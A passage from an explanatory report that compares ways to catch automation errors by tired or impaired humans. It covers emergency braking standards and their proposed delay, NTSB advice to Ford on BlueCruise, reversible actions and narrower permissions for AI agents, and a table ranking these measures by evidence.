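Emergency braking works whether the driver is alert, drunk or asleep. A US standard NHTSA issued in 2024 requires new cars to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake at speeds of up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph, about the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, would slow to about 39 mph before hitting a stopped car if it braked as hard, and from the same distance, as needed to stop from 62 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

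*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in late November NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to comply with the braking requirement. The agency's head said the technology had progressed less than expected. Braking for no reason is also dangerous, so there is a case for taking the time to get the technology right. But the delay would leave more new cars dependent on a driver noticing what the automation missed.

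Ford also let drivers turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering, and set the speed up to 20 mph over the limit. Neither Ford driver had turned the braking off. The NTSB has asked Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to cap the speed at what the system can handle. This would restrict drivers somewhat, but only while they are handing over part of the driving.

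In offices, the equivalent is to make actions reversible. A billing program could hold refunds for a day before paying them. Suppose the engineer catches 40% of errors in the evening and someone checking the totals the next day catches 70% of the rest. Only 18% of errors would then reach customers, down from 60% without the second check. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, and the delay would help only if someone checked the totals.

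An employer can also limit what an agent may do, but this protects a tired user only if the limit blocks the action outright. If the agent asks for permission instead, the tired user still has to decide, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved even a dangerous command. If an agent can prepare a database deletion but never run it, the user has nothing to approve at night. Someone else will have to run the deletion in the morning, and if the limits block too much useful work, engineers will look for ways around them.

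Some work can't be made reversible. A surgeon can't undo a cut, and a company can't take back a confidential email once someone has read it. Such work needs either a system reliable enough to go unchecked or a person fit to check it.

### Ranking the measures

The table puts the measures in order of how directly the evidence shows that they reduce harm or escaped errors.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tested only in cars? | Main cost |
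|---|---|---|---|
| System that needs no human fallback | Comparisons of robotaxi and human crash rates over many millions of miles | Yes | Expensive to build and limited to certain places |
| Lockout for alcohol | Re-arrest rates of convicted drivers with interlocks | Yes | Nuisance for sober drivers, and false alarms if every car had one |
| Own answer before the AI's | Controlled experiments on AI advice | No | Extra work, and people also reject good advice |
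| Practice with failures | Simulator experiment on how much people check | No | Training time |
| Check by a rested person | Hospital shift trials with conflicting results, none involving AI | No | Delay or more staff |
| Shared steering | Studies of driver engagement | Yes | Less precise steering, and no help in hands-free systems |
| Driver monitoring | Tests of what the system detects | Yes | Annoying warnings and loss of privacy |
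| Reversible actions and narrower permissions for AI agents | Mostly reasoning from how errors cause harm | No | Slower work |

A measure's low place in the table can reflect a lack of trials more than a weak idea. Holding a permanent change until morning is near the bottom because nobody seems to have tested it with AI agents, but it needs few resources and relies on little beyond the engineer sleeping first. A company could test it within a few months by randomly assigning teams either to approve permanent changes at any hour or to hold evening ones until the next day, then counting the errors that reached customers and the hours customers waited.
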